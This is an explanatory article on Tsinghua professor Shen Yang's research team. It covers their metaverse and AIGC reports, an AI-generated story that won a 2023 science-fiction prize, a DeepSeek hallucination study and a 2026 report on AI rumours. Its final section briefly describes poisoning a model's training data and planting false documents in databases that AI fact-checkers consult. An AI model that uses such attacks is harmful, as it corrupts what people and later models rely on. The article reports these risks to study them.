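# Shen Yang of Tsinghua University on the social risks of generative AI

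## Shen Yang's path from online opinion research to AI

Shen Yang (沈阳) is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies online media and artificial intelligence. Chinese media often quote him on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. He also leads a research team that has published slide reports on new technologies since 2015. The early reports covered new media and virtual reality. In 2021 the team turned to the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds that was then a popular topic in the Chinese technology industry. From 2023 on, it wrote mostly about AI.

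According to Tsinghua University, Shen holds appointments in its School of Journalism and its School of Artificial Intelligence. At the School of Journalism, he directs the New Media Research Center and the Metaverse Culture Laboratory. He serves as an expert on nearly ten special committees of ministries and commissions, and is the principal expert on a major National Social Science Fund project on internet governance. These roles show that officials consult him, but the university does not name the ministries or describe his advice, so his influence on them is unclear.

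He became a professor at 34, though the university does not say where. *AI模拟社会研究资料* (2026), which his team published under its newer name, Qingxin Research (清新研究), describes him as a professor of computing, information management, journalism and AI at successive stages of his career. That background fits the oldest item in the team's list of its own work, a 2007 article in which Shen proposed principles for passing information from one virtual world to another.

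### From posts to advice

Much of Shen's work before AI was in online public-opinion research (舆情研究), the Chinese field that tracks and analyses what people say online, often for government bodies and companies. Analysts collect posts that mention a subject, sort them by topic and tone, and trace how the discussion spreads. They then tell a client what is happening and what to do about it. Tsinghua credits Shen with designing a platform that processes more than 100 million data entries a day.

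His team gave a worked example in the opening chapters of Tsinghua University's *元宇宙发展研究报告2.0版* (2022), its second report on the metaverse. The researchers collected online discussion of the metaverse from January 2021 to early January 2022 and ranked the ten complaints that drew the most attention. Training courses that cheated their buyers came first, with a "heat" score of 124,711, more than the other nine complaints combined. Leaks of private data scored 3,952 and the decline of humanity 1,102. In other words, people were angry about being cheated and much less worried about what the technology might do to them later. The slides give no formula for heat, so the ranking is more useful than the scores.

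To trace the spread, the team used a rule familiar from stock trading. It treated the idea as having broken out in a province once the seven-day average level of discussion there rose above the fourteen-day average. Beijing came first, on 11 October 2021, and Tibet, Qinghai, Ningxia, Inner Mongolia and Heilongjiang came last, between 30 October and 3 November. This rule can date a rise in interest, but it cannot show who passed the idea to whom.

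The team also compared the daily number of posts with the average share price of the ten largest metaverse companies from late November 2021 to early January 2022. It found a correlation of 0.545, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. The square of that is about 0.30, so even if the posts influenced prices, they would account for less than a third of the variation. The team saw no clear lag between the two. Posts may have influenced prices, prices may have influenced posts, or news such as Facebook's change of name to Meta may have influenced both.

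Lin (2021), an arts researcher in Shandong with no stated tie to Shen's team, described the usual advisory routine in a memo for culture and tourism officials and proposed copying it for the metaverse. In that routine, observers at fixed points online and offline report immediately, experts meet regularly to assess the reports, and decision-makers get the results without delay. Shen's team went further and turned opinion data into a risk score. Its scheme for rating metaverse products combined technical data with what people posted, and it counted false information among the risks.

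This work probably shaped some of Shen's later concerns about AI. Online opinion research treats posts as evidence of what people think, and that evidence becomes less reliable once machines can write the posts. The 2022 slides respond to posts claiming that the novelist Liu Cixin had attacked the metaverse as a dead end for humanity, citing an interview in which Liu said he had never commented on it. The slides also mention deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered sound, images or video that pass for recordings of real people or events) as a danger to users of virtual humans. Three years later a postdoctoral researcher on the team, Zhang (2025), in *DeepSeek与AI幻觉*, described a "snowball effect" of false AI-made text on the Chinese internet.

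### The metaverse reports

The team published its first metaverse report on 16 September 2021 and called it the first from academia. The report divided the subject into physics, geography, psychology, the logic of events, and ethics. Its ethics section argued that many of the risks needed legislation. Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app, carried a video version.

Version 2.0 followed on 21 January 2022 and added a sixth heading, mathematics. The team defined the metaverse as both the next form of the internet and a new form of society. People would share three-dimensional spaces with virtual humans and robots, and own and trade digital goods there. The slides cover topics ranging from the refresh rate of headsets to whether a low-resolution "digital soul" could live for ever.

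The chapter on risks is more sober. It covers speculation and fraud, monopoly by the platforms that already dominate the Chinese internet, motion sickness, addiction, and a loss of the sense of self after long stays in virtual worlds. The team expected the metaverse to threaten the jobs of drivers, cashiers, tour guides and presenters while creating new ones, such as designing faces for avatars. The social app Soul then had about 80 of these designers, very few compared with the number of drivers in China.

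The boldest claims are about sales of virtual-reality (VR) headsets, which replace the wearer's view, and augmented-reality (AR) glasses, which add digital images to it. The team called its outlook for VR optimistic.

| Year | VR headsets (millions) | AR glasses (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, actual | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| 2022, forecast | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| 2025, forecast | 31.1 | 23.0 |
| 2030, forecast | 94.9 | 499.3 |

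After 2025, the figures have VR sales growing by 25 per cent every year and AR sales by 85 per cent. The team gave no reason in the slides why either rate should hold for so long. On the next slide, it noted that the market had grown far less between 2016 and 2020 than analysts had predicted in 2016, and it blamed immature technology, high costs and a bubble. It also expected an Apple headset to set off rapid growth in the market, and repeated an analyst's forecast that Apple would ship three million in 2023. Apple did not start selling its first headset, the Vision Pro, until February 2024.

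The team's warning about stock market speculation proved more accurate than the Apple forecast. The team counted 117 Chinese metaverse stocks, found that 108 of them had risen since the start of November 2021, and expected the bubble to deflate while the long-term trend stayed upward. The best-known metaverse stocks, at least, soon fell. China Electronics News (2022) reported that by April 2022 Meta had lost more than 40 per cent of its market value since its peak the previous September, and the gaming platform Roblox nearly 56 per cent since January. Shanghai, Wuhan and other cities still kept the metaverse in their official plans, and one bad quarter on the stock market does not refute a forecast for 2030.

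The team also fell behind its own schedule. In January 2022 it planned to reach version 5.0 by February 2023, but its later publication lists show a version 4.0 in 2023 and no version 5.0. By then the team had turned to another subject.

### The reports on AI-generated content

That subject was AIGC, short for "AI-generated content", the usual Chinese label for both AI-made material and the technology that makes it. A textbook from Tsinghua University Press defines it as the automatic generation of text, images, audio, video and other content. The label was in use before the AI boom. CAICT, a research academy that advises the Chinese government, published its *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper* before ChatGPT launched, and the paper deals mainly with shopping, film and television, and news.

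A generative model learns patterns from a very large number of examples. A text model learns to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. This basic step does not check whether the result is true.

Shen's team released version 1.0 of its survey, Tsinghua University's *AIGC发展研究* (2023), on 17 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. A second version came out the same year. *AIGC发展研究* (2024) appeared in September 2024, and version 3.0, with the same title, followed two months later. A fourth version was on the team's list by March 2026. The biographies at the front of the surveys list only a chair in journalism for Shen in May 2023, but by September 2024 they add the School of Artificial Intelligence. The team's research interests also shifted towards the industrial use of large models, AI in medicine,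 and AI in the arts, where Shen had by then won a prize with a story he made with AI.

Like the metaverse reports, the AIGC surveys are slides, produced quickly and numbered like software. The first metaverse survey of 2022 was "revision 0.95.2" and the first AIGC survey "revision 0.91", with a request on the title page that readers point out errors. This format gives officials and managers an overview of a field while it is still new to them, and lets the team correct mistakes in the next revision. The slides are also good evidence of what the team believed on a given date.

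They are much weaker as evidence that the beliefs were right. Slides leave little room for methods, and readers usually cannot repeat the calculations. Checking can be hasty. The text on one slide in the second metaverse report still begins with "Aenean commodo dolor", placeholder Latin from design templates. The slides also mix analysis with promotion. The same report advertises the team's humanoid robot and an index app, and at the time the team was designing metaverse projects for more than 40 industries. None of this makes the risk chapters wrong, but the team had a commercial interest in the sales curve because it was selling metaverse projects.

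### The DeepSeek guides and the question of authorship

The team found its largest audience in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention with its AI models. According to Shenzhen Daily's *Tsinghua's DeepSeek guide goes viral* (2025), the team's *DeepSeek from Beginner to Mastery* stood out among the tutorials filling social media, which covered using DeepSeek for everything from wedding invitations to fortune-telling. The 104-page manual from the Metaverse Culture Laboratory covers theory and practical skills for beginners and advanced users. A companion guide dealt with using DeepSeek at work. With these guides, the team moved from mostly predicting what a technology would become, as it had in its surveys, to teaching people to use a product.

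The team says its DeepSeek reports had drawn nearly 100 million reads by March 2026. This figure warrants caution because the team's counts for its metaverse reports conflict. In January 2022 it claimed more than ten million readers for the first metaverse report alone, but in 2026 it claimed nearly ten million reads for all the metaverse reports combined. Press coverage does confirm that the 2025 guide circulated widely.

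As the guide spread, reposts credited it to different people. A blogger on Baidu's cloud site, 公子世无双 (2025), in *2025清华DeepSeek指南*, attributed it to Tsinghua's computer science department and claimed, falsely, that a Tsinghua institute had developed DeepSeek. *How to Use DeepSeek*, a repost by Data Thinking Notes, comes closer and credits a postdoctoral team at the laboratory. That fits the group's other work. You Keke, a postdoctoral researcher, was the lead writer of its 2021 report on virtual humans, and Zhang is named on the report about false output from DeepSeek. One copy of Zhang's report ends by inviting readers to follow a video channel about finding customers with AI, under the name of someone not mentioned on the title page. Yin's slides, *AIGC如何助力工作和学习*, borrow the laboratory's standing more openly, reproducing its whole list of reports in a talk that carries only Yin's name.

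Even a genuine report is hard to attribute to one person, because most title pages credit the "@新媒沈阳 team", after the name Shen uses on social media. Figures for the team's size vary. In January 2022 it consisted of 28 researchers, students and assistants. In September 2024 the team claimed nearly 800 core members, only about 20 of them in academic research, and two months later it described an academic team of nearly 40.

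The team has shared credit with AI since 2023, when the first AIGC survey listed "AIGC" beside the team on its title page. AI's role had grown much larger by March 2026, when the team stated that no human had taken part in its report on simulating societies with AI except to start the project. Commercial models gathered the material, built the slides and checked the result. Shen is listed among those who started the project. 清新研究's *AIGC自进化研究报告* (2026), released the same month, covers AI systems that improve through use and keeps the familiar slide format.

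A sentence in one of these documents is therefore weak evidence of what Shen thinks. His signed articles are better evidence. In *Global Times* on 1 April 2020, he wrote that the pandemic had brought forward much that should have arrived later, and that people were spending about eight hours a day online that February. In the same newspaper in November 2021, he and Xiang Anling called for the metaverse to develop healthily, and for what was false to be separated from what was true.

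## The AI-written story that won a prize in 2023

In October 2023 Shen won a second prize in a science-fiction competition in the eastern province of Jiangsu with *The Land of Machine Memories* (机忆之地), a story he had generated with AI. The story is the best-documented case of his own creative work with AI, and it started an argument about who had written it and whether the judges should have known.

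The heroine, Li Xiao, is a neural engineer who explores the metaverse. An experiment goes wrong and erases her memories of her family, and she sets off with an AI friend called Neura to recover them. The Chinese title is a pun that replaces the first character of the word for "memory" with a similar-sounding one meaning "machine".

The work is a short story, as Tsinghua University calls it, though English-language reports often called it a novel. It has 5,915 Chinese characters, which would be roughly 4,000 words in English.

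### Sixty-six rounds of prompting

According to China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come*, Shen worked on the story on and off for three hours and went through 66 rounds of dialogue with an AI program. This produced a draft of 43,061 characters. The program also supplied the title, the illustrations and the pen name, which English-language reports translate as QuartZen or SiliconZen.

The program could take only a limited amount of text into account at once, so Shen built the story in parts. He typed in a few keywords and got a complete outline within seconds. He then filled out the outline, settled the idea for each paragraph in turn, and put the pieces together.

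Readers commenting on *AI wins literary prize?* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, had found the story on WeChat, along with early drafts and many of the prompts. One of them, Jonathan Smith, reported that many prompts simply told the program to generate the next numbered paragraph in strict accordance with the outline. Others repeatedly called for wildly creative and shocking writing, but Smith thought the results were dry.

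The program also needed a person to correct it. When Shen asked it to rewrite a passage in the style of Franz Kafka, it mentioned Kafka instead of imitating him, writing that the heroine stood there like a character in Kafka's works. The remedy, according to Beijing News as quoted by Language Log, was to add an instruction not to use the word "Kafka".

It is harder to say how much of the final text is Shen's. *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition*, in the science-fiction magazine Locus, described the text as written entirely by AI "with some editing". If the published figures are right, he discarded about six of every seven characters. However, the drafts on WeChat may not have been that long. Smith first thought the competition entry was an extract from a much longer work, but looked again and decided that the drafts were not much longer than the entry. Another reader, Philip Hand,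 estimated the text at just under 30,000 characters, but Hand's line counts multiply to only about 4,000.

The 43,061 figure may count everything the program wrote over the 66 rounds, including the attempts Shen rejected. If so, he was mostly choosing between versions rather than cutting down a long manuscript, which is still real work, though different from writing sentences. The coverage that Language Log had seen did not name the model, so other people could copy his method but not repeat the exercise exactly.

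The ending depended heavily on Shen's choices. In the version Smith described, the adventure is a simulation and the heroine wakes up in hospital with her family and friends around her. Shen kept asking for rewrites, and eventually the program produced a speech in which Neura tells Li that emotions are a response to emptiness and can never be fully satisfied, because emptiness is eternal.

Shen told China Daily that this passage had shocked him. He called it "emergence", meaning that AI had knowledge or behaviour beyond human regulation. Chen Huimin, an assistant professor at his school with a doctorate in computer science, told the newspaper that the term means a sudden change in what a model can do once it reaches a certain size, which is the usual technical definition. One passage from one model cannot show such a change, because researchers would have to give the same task to smaller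 and larger models and look for a jump. The speech also has a simpler explanation. Such models learn from human writing, in which the link between desire and emptiness is an old theme, and Shen kept asking until he got an ending he liked.

Tsinghua University also credits his team with more than 10,000 AI-generated paintings and more than 1,000 pieces of music. Shen made *Chinese Mythology*, which the university describes as China's first AI micro-short film, with the state broadcaster CCTV. The number of paintings and pieces of music shows how easy production had become, but not how good the work was. The story is more useful evidence of quality because outside judges compared it with work by people.

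### How the judges voted

The Jiangsu Popular Science Writers Association ran the competition, then in its fifth year, for young writers of popular science and science fiction. Fu Changyi, director of the association's science-fiction committee, told China Daily that the competition was mainly for beginners aged 14 to 45, with college students the most important group. The rules did not ban AI. Fu knew about Shen's research and invited him to enter.

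The competition had nearly 200 entries. China Daily reports 90 winners, but the prizes it lists add up to 65: six special prizes, 14 first prizes, 18 second prizes and 27 third prizes. Shen won one of the second prizes, so about one entry in five did at least as well as his.

A work needed recommendations from five of the six judges for a special prize and from three for a second prize. Shen's story got exactly three, so it won a second prize.

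Accounts differ on who knew about the AI. The Wuhan Evening News, as relayed by Language Log, reported that Fu was a judge and did not tell the others because he wanted to see how they would judge the story. China Daily also reported that Fu kept it from the judges, and added that only one of the six realised AI had been used. That judge had experimented with AI writing, and voted against the story because it lacked emotion. 吴 (2025) later wrote in an academic article, *人工智能文学主体性问题反思*, that none of the expert judges noticed. The earlier reports are more reliable on this point because they drew on interviews with the people involved.

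If Fu was one of the six judges and voted for the story, only two of its three votes came from judges who had not been told, and two votes were not enough for a second prize. None of these accounts gives his vote.

Even the judges who spoke well of the story qualified their praise. Wang Yanzhong, a science-fiction novelist who had not realized that AI was involved, thought the story outstanding "compared with the works of beginners" and praised its density of knowledge. Suo Hefu, another novelist on the jury, found it disjointed and weak as literature but still gave it 72 points, while some human entries got only 27. Fu thought it opened reasonably well but failed to develop, and that it fell short of the usual standard for publication. Hand, who read it but had no vote, called the prose "naff" and compared it to the translated-sounding style of much Chinese pulp fiction, though nothing in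 it struck Hand as inhuman.

### The argument over authorship and disclosure

Shen's main argument for his method was that other people could use it. He planned to publish the process so that anyone could "create good fiction with AI", according to a South China Morning Post headline reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Journalism professor Shen Yang plans to detail his creation process* (2023). The prompts, which readers can see on WeChat, suggest that the method is easy to learn but that good results still depend on the user's ability to recognise a bad story.

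He was less open before the judging. The Dangerous Economist's *Robots writing science fiction* (2024) quotes a report by the news site Cybernews that Shen was the only contestant to use a pseudonym. His real name might well have given the judges a clue. Still, he broke no rule against AI, and it was Fu who decided not to tell the jury. Fu called it "a bit like an experiment", but it was unfair to the other entrants, who were competing for the same prizes.

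The same Cybernews report mentioned a Berlin-based photographer who had won a Sony World Photography Award that April with an AI-generated image and then rejected the prize. Tsinghua, by contrast, still lists Shen's award as a win in "a human competition". In his comments to China Daily, Shen admitted that AI could be "stupid", citing the Kafka sentence, but he did not discuss whether the judges should have been told that the story was AI-written.

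Some of the criticism was about what would happen to writers if many people followed his example. Fu Ruchu, an editorial director at the People's Literature Publishing House, praised the story's logical consistency and thought it hard to identify as AI writing. She also warned that AI could threaten fiction writers' jobs and permanently damage literary language. Her warning about jobs applies even if the story isn't good, because publishers that can get passable fiction in three hours may pay less for the work of people who need three months.

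Writers of Chinese web fiction were already facing that problem. According to 吴, opposition to AI at first dominated their forums, while a minority quietly used it and rarely joined the argument. On platforms that reward frequent updates, many writers now leave the outline and first draft entirely to AI and concentrate on revising. Shen worked in a similar way, but these writers do it for a living. The opponents had reason to worry, because anyone who refused to use AI had to compete with people who could publish faster.

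Science-fiction writers are also divided over AI. Ji Shaoting, a member of the China Writers Association's science fiction committee, told China Daily in February 2025 that some were boycotting it while others used it to fill in content. Ji found its output boring and thought it mostly rearranged existing texts. The novelist Liu Cixin was more impressed by the technology but did not want to use it, explaining in Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* that a writer's greatest joy lies in independent, personal creation.

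In *语言与经验*, the critic 南 (2025) raised the more basic objection that a language model can express a thought perfectly well from word statistics alone, but has no lived experience behind its text. In this view, AI is a tool for producing literature and cannot take part in history as a writer does. Neura's speech about emptiness fits this description, because the program that wrote it had never lost anything or missed anyone, whatever a reader may feel on reading it.

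吴 disagrees with treating AI as only a tool, and sees the person and the machine as taking part in a joint activity. The person who reads, sorts and rewrites the output is its first reader as well as one of its authors. This describes Shen's three hours better than the claim that AI did everything, but it is less convincing as an argument that the program is an author too. Shen decided to write a story, chose between the endings and entered the competition. He could have explained any of those decisions to the judges and, unlike the program, been held to account for them.

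The novelist 刘 (2025), in *人工智能赋能的科幻创作路径革新*, described a practical compromise in a science-fiction writing course at Chongqing University. Students use AI at five stages, from building a setting to adapting the finished story as a short drama, but under a "non-substitution principle", AI should assist students and not replace them. Shen's experiment would break this principle, because he gave the program the work that a writing course is meant to teach.

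### What one prize is worth as evidence

The result shows that by late 2023 an experienced user could produce a story with AI that half of a small jury would recommend in a contest for beginners. That was news at the time. But Fu's experiment included only one AI story, made by an expert he had picked, and at least one judge recognized it as AI-written. A fair test would have needed many AI stories, made by people with different levels of skill and mixed in with human ones, and judges who didn't know which were which.

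Later cases suggest the problem has moved well beyond beginners' contests. 吴 points to the Japanese novelist Rie Kudan, who won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's leading literary awards, after working with ChatGPT. New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (May 2026) described "The Serpent in the Grove", a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize that had beaten 7,806 rivals, as allegedly AI-written. If the allegation is true, that win is much stronger evidence of what AI can do than Shen's.

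Editors now have to look for signs that AI wrote a submission. In 科普时报 (2025), the editor of a science-fiction column in a Chinese popular-science newspaper described almost publishing a story submitted by an 11-year-old boy. The writing had seemed fine, but two illustrations matched the text too closely, which made the editor suspicious. When asked, the boy cheerfully admitted that AI had made the story and said he hoped it would still be published. The editor rejected it on the grounds that a newspaper should print human thought, and would presumably have rejected Shen's story, with its AI illustrations, as well.

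Contests have not agreed on how to handle AI entries. Fu planned to keep accepting them in 2024. That year the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran a competition open to human, AI and hybrid works. Its head judge, Park (2026), later analysed the competition in *Creative Writing and AI*. The novelist 陈 (2025) argues in *人工智能时代的科幻创作* that literary institutions need to update their rules to deal with copyright, ethics and authorship.

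In copyright cases over AI-made work, Chinese courts have looked at what the human user contributed. In November 2023, a few weeks after Shen's prize, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture made with Stable Diffusion because the user's prompts and settings reflected personal choices. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu, refused to protect AI-made pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the user could not show enough original input. Both cases were about images, and neither binds other courts. But if a court applied the same reasoning to *The Land of Machine Memories*, Shen's best evidence of authorship would be his record of 66 rounds of prompts and his cuts, and the claim that AI had made the whole story would count against him.

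## The 2025 DeepSeek report and the risk of false information

In February 2025, while its DeepSeek user guides were spreading online, Shen's team published *DeepSeek与AI幻觉* ("DeepSeek and AI hallucination"), a set of slides on what the model gets wrong. The slides list the postdoctoral researcher Zhang Jiacheng alongside the team. A hallucination is output from an AI model that is false or unsupported but presented as fact, which Zhang defines more plainly as talking nonsense with a straight face.

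In the first example, someone asked DeepSeek how the financial industry was using it. DeepSeek replied that a leading bank had used it to find hidden reasons why small firms default, and had cut its bad-loan ratio by 4.2 percentage points. It added that Guosen Securities had put a version of the model in its phone app and reduced the risk of data leaks by 90 per cent. The exact figures make these results look as if someone had measured them. Zhang does not explain how the team established that the results were invented, and nobody could check the first one because DeepSeek did not name the bank.

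In a similar case reported by TechNode, a Weibo user tried a DeepSeek-based analysis tool from Tiger Brokers. The tool's output put e-commerce at 55 per cent of Alibaba's revenue, with a peak of 80 per cent, and cloud services at more than 20 per cent. The user compared these figures with Alibaba's accounts and found that the AI had made them up.

Zhang divides hallucinations into two kinds. A factual hallucination contradicts verifiable facts, while a faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the material supplied. If someone asks whether people with diabetes can eat honey in place of sugar, an answer that honey helps keep blood sugar steady is a factual hallucination, because honey raises it. An answer that honey is full of vitamins and good for the immune system is a faithfulness hallucination in Zhang's scheme, because it ignores the question.

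Zhang gives four causes. The training data contains errors, such as outdated medical papers, and the model repeats them. Some questions go beyond that data, such as how melting Antarctic ice will affect African farming. The data also stops at a certain date, so the model invents later events. Finally, when a question is vague, the model has to guess what the user wants. In each case the model continues with likely text, and a request for business success stories is very likely to produce a story about a bank with an impressive percentage.

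### What the team measured

The team tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly; DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers; Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max; and ByteDance's Doubao. For the first test, the team generated 100 prompts that imitated those of ordinary users, and people judged the answers. For the second, it drew 300 factual questions on subjects such as health, history and music, and compared the models' answers with a key. It then repeated both tests on the two DeepSeek models with web search switched on.

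| Model | 100 everyday prompts | With web search | 300 factual questions | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2% | 0% | 29.67% | 24.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 0% | 22.33% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2% | not given | 27.67% | not given |
| Doubao | 0% | not given | 19% | not given |

For the DeepSeek models, the first and third columns show results with search off. Zhang does not say whether search was on for Qwen and Doubao. If Doubao was searching the web, its lead over the others means little.

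Chance also affects rates measured on samples this small. A rough 95 per cent margin for a rate p measured on n questions is 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). On the factual questions, this is 1.96 × √(0.2967 × 0.7033/300), or about 5.2 percentage points, for V3 and about 4.7 points for R1. V3's true rate on questions like these could therefore be anywhere from 24.5 to 34.8 per cent, and R1's from 17.6 to 27.0 per cent.

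R1 probably made fewer factual errors than V3, even though the two ranges overlap. The gap between them is 7.3 points, with a margin of √(5.2² + 4.7²), or about 7.0 points, so the true difference could be close to zero or as large as 14 points. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but Zhang published only the totals. The 3.3-point gap between R1 and Doubao is well within the margin. On the everyday prompts, R1 did worse than V3 by a single answer.

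The factual rates are about ten times the everyday ones because many of the 300 questions were hard or contained traps. One asked why Li Kui, a hero of the classic novel *Water Margin*, wreaked havoc on Mount Wutai, but it was another hero, Lu Zhishen, who did so. Doubao pointed this out, while the other three models each invented a different reason for Li Kui's rampage. DeepSeek-V3's rate of 29.67 per cent therefore does not mean that it was wrong in three of every ten ordinary conversations.

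### Why other tests gave different rates

Zhang also cited a result that seems to contradict the team's own. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a client's documents, had asked both DeepSeek models to summarise articles. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported hallucinations in 14.3 per cent of R1's summaries and 3.9 per cent of V3's. Zhang explained that reasoning can remove some logical mistakes but can also encourage a model to fill gaps too neatly. If a scientist invented something in 1990, for instance, the model may add a Nobel Prize in 1995 that the scientist never won.

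Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much* describes follow-up tests in which researchers gave V3 R1's written reasoning to help it summarise. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, to 3.3 per cent. When they told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5 per cent. Reasoning was therefore probably not the main problem.

R1 was adding outside information to its summaries. Given a short text about the programme *Weekly Idol*, it called the programme South Korean, which is true but was not in the text. Five people then checked 50 pairs of summaries in which Vectara's software had flagged one model and not the other. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, but 33 of R1's were harmless additions of this kind, against seven of V3's. That left 13 harmful cases for R1 and 12 for V3. The pairs were chosen because the software's results for the two models differed,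 so the counts do not measure how often either model hallucinates in general.

The rates also depended on which software judged the summaries. When Vectara used pairs of other language models to mark the same summaries, R1's rate was between 3.1 and 4.4 per cent and V3's between 2.0 and 3.0 per cent. R1 still did worse, but no longer by a factor of four. Vectara found that its own software's judgements matched people's more often than those of any alternative it tried, though it has a commercial interest in that finding.

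"South Korean" counts as a faithfulness hallucination in the summary, although it would be a correct answer in a quiz about television. A model that readily adds outside knowledge can therefore do well on the team's 300 questions but badly on Vectara's summaries.

*A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, ranked 37 models and scored the two kinds of hallucination separately, with higher scores being better. Its results support this reading. R1 scored higher than V3 for avoiding factual hallucinations (52 to 49), but V3 scored higher for faithfulness (80 to 68), which put it ahead overall (65 to 60). Doubao 1.5 Pro was the best Chinese model with 73, which agrees with Doubao's first place in the team's test. The agreement is only rough, because the developers of Doubao and DeepSeek may have changed their models between February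 and September.

HKU Business School also concluded that reasoning models hallucinate less, but the scores in its table are mixed. Claude 4 Opus scored 83 with reasoning and 80 without, while Grok 3 scored 53 with reasoning and 60 without.

None of these rates applies to the models people use in late 2026. Vectara has since introduced a larger and harder test, so scores on its old test cannot be compared with newer ones. Hallucination is still a problem, though. Three models in the Hong Kong ranking scored 100 for faithfulness, but the best factual score was 73. Yu Guoming, Jin Liping and Su Fang wrote in January 2026 that technical fixes alone could hardly eliminate hallucination. The consequences of errors are also changing. At a Global Times forum in June 2025, Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, said that models now produce software and decisions as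 well as text, and that a hallucination in a self-driving system could cause a crash.

### Remedies and the case for creative errors

Zhang recommends that ordinary users switch on web search, check one AI's answers with another, and write more careful prompts. The team measured only the effect of web search. It cut V3's factual error rate by 5 percentage points and R1's by 3.3, which is less than the margin of error for two separate samples. R1 still got about one question in five wrong with search on.

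One of Zhang's examples shows the weakness of the second remedy. The team asked which song contained a verse about birds paying homage to the phoenix. All four models got it wrong, and V3 and Doubao named the same wrong song, so a user who checked one against the other would have taken the agreement as confirmation. A second opinion would have helped on the Li Kui question, because the models gave conflicting stories.

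Zhang sensibly advises telling a model to answer from the Chinese pharmacopoeia and to admit when it has no reliable data. Zhang also suggests typing "temperature=0.3" into the prompt, which may make the model write more cautiously but does not change its temperature setting. Temperature controls how readily a model chooses less likely words, and software sets it outside the conversation.

Zhang proposes that developers let models consult trusted databases before answering. A table of risky uses lists medical diagnosis, stock tips and comforting replies to seriously ill patients as extremely dangerous. It may be the most useful part of the slides, because it shows readers when to be careful regardless of the average error rate.

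Zhang ends by arguing that hallucination has creative value. The main example is David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design and whose team used "hallucination" in the titles of several papers. Another is a catheter that Caltech researchers designed with AI, which cut the number of bacteria swimming upstream a hundredfold in experiments. Both teams wanted to create something new and tested it in a laboratory, whereas no experiment could make the invented bank result true, because it was a claim about something that had supposedly already happened.

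The examples support the narrower conclusion that unlikely output is valuable where someone can test it or where truth does not matter, as in Shen's prize-winning story. Yu and colleagues take roughly this view and argue that tolerance for hallucination should vary with the use. Zhang also credits DeepMind with finding that "surreal" boundaries in AI image analysis helped self-driving cars in fog, but does not name a paper. Zhang advises more caution the more detailed an answer is, and the same caution applies to this claim.

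### How the Whisper example changed

Zhang also cites the case of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. According to the slide, nearly all of the more than 26,000 automatically transcribed medical records contained invented material, with serious effects on patients' health and the medical system.

The original investigation, by Burke and Schellmann of the Associated Press, is *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (2024). They reported that a developer had found hallucinations in nearly all of the 26,000 transcripts he had made himself, but the article does not call these medical records. The slide's figures of 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems are also in the article, where they refer to users of a Whisper-based tool that the company Nabla had adapted to medical language. The reporters wrote that harm to patients was hard to determine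 because consultations are confidential. The garbled sentence about a dead father that Zhang quotes does not appear in the article.

The findings were worrying even without these changes. Researchers found 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets, about 1.4 per cent, and judged nearly 40 per cent of the hallucinations harmful or concerning. Nabla's tool also erased the original audio, so doctors could not go back and check. The slide joined these two separate facts into a much more alarming claim that its source does not support. In June 2025 Liu Jia, a master's student at the Beijing Institute of Technology, used almost the same wording in a talk on hallucination. Liu may have copied Zhang's slide or an earlier Chinese account that both had used, but in either case people spread the error and did not need AI to do so.

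### AI-made rumours, deepfakes and content pollution

Shen's name appears on a later document about deliberate deception, *AI谣言深度研究报告* ("In-depth research report on AI rumours"), from March 2026. The cover credits Zhang Shiyao, another postdoctoral researcher, with help from AI. The last page lists Zhang and Shen as the compilers and says that people checked the key content. The general position can therefore be attributed to both of them, but no particular sentence can be assumed to be Shen's own.

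They define an AI rumour as false or highly misleading information that AI has played a key part in creating, faking, packaging or spreading. A rumour can therefore qualify even if a person wrote it and AI only spread it. A typical rumour goes through five stages. Someone generates the material, makes it look authoritative, and tests it through minor accounts and fringe chat groups. Bots and recommendation systems then amplify it, and users carry it to other platforms as screenshots and clips, without the context that might have exposed it.

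The DeepSeek report uses psychology to explain why people believe such material. Busy readers rarely examine evidence and rely instead on cues such as a confident tone or a realistic picture, which AI can easily imitate. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled financial markets before local police and firefighters denied that there had been an explosion. The report notes that the picture only had to look like breaking news, so it did not have to be perfect.

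The statistics in the document are weaker than the examples. The compilers rank six factors that help a rumour to spread, but the weights range only from 14.6 to 18.0 per cent, close to the 16.7 per cent each would have if all were equal. They also report a correlation of −0.217 between the complexity of a rumour's media and its popularity, and conclude that elaborate fakes spread less well. Squaring that correlation shows that complexity would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in popularity.

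The harm they describe goes beyond the people who are fooled. Once everyone knows that video can be faked, someone caught on a real recording can dismiss it as a deepfake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend, and it makes genuine evidence less useful.

Both documents deal with content pollution, the build-up of false or worthless AI-made material online, where people read it and later models may be trained on it. Zhang Jiacheng was mainly concerned with accidental pollution. DeepSeek was easy to use, so people were posting large amounts of its output, errors included. The 2026 compilers also warn of sabotage. Changing as little as 0.001 per cent of a model's training text could, they say, bias the model permanently, and an attacker could plant false documents in a database that an AI fact-checker consults. If they are right, two of Zhang Jiacheng's remedies, web search and trusted databases,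 are also open to attack.

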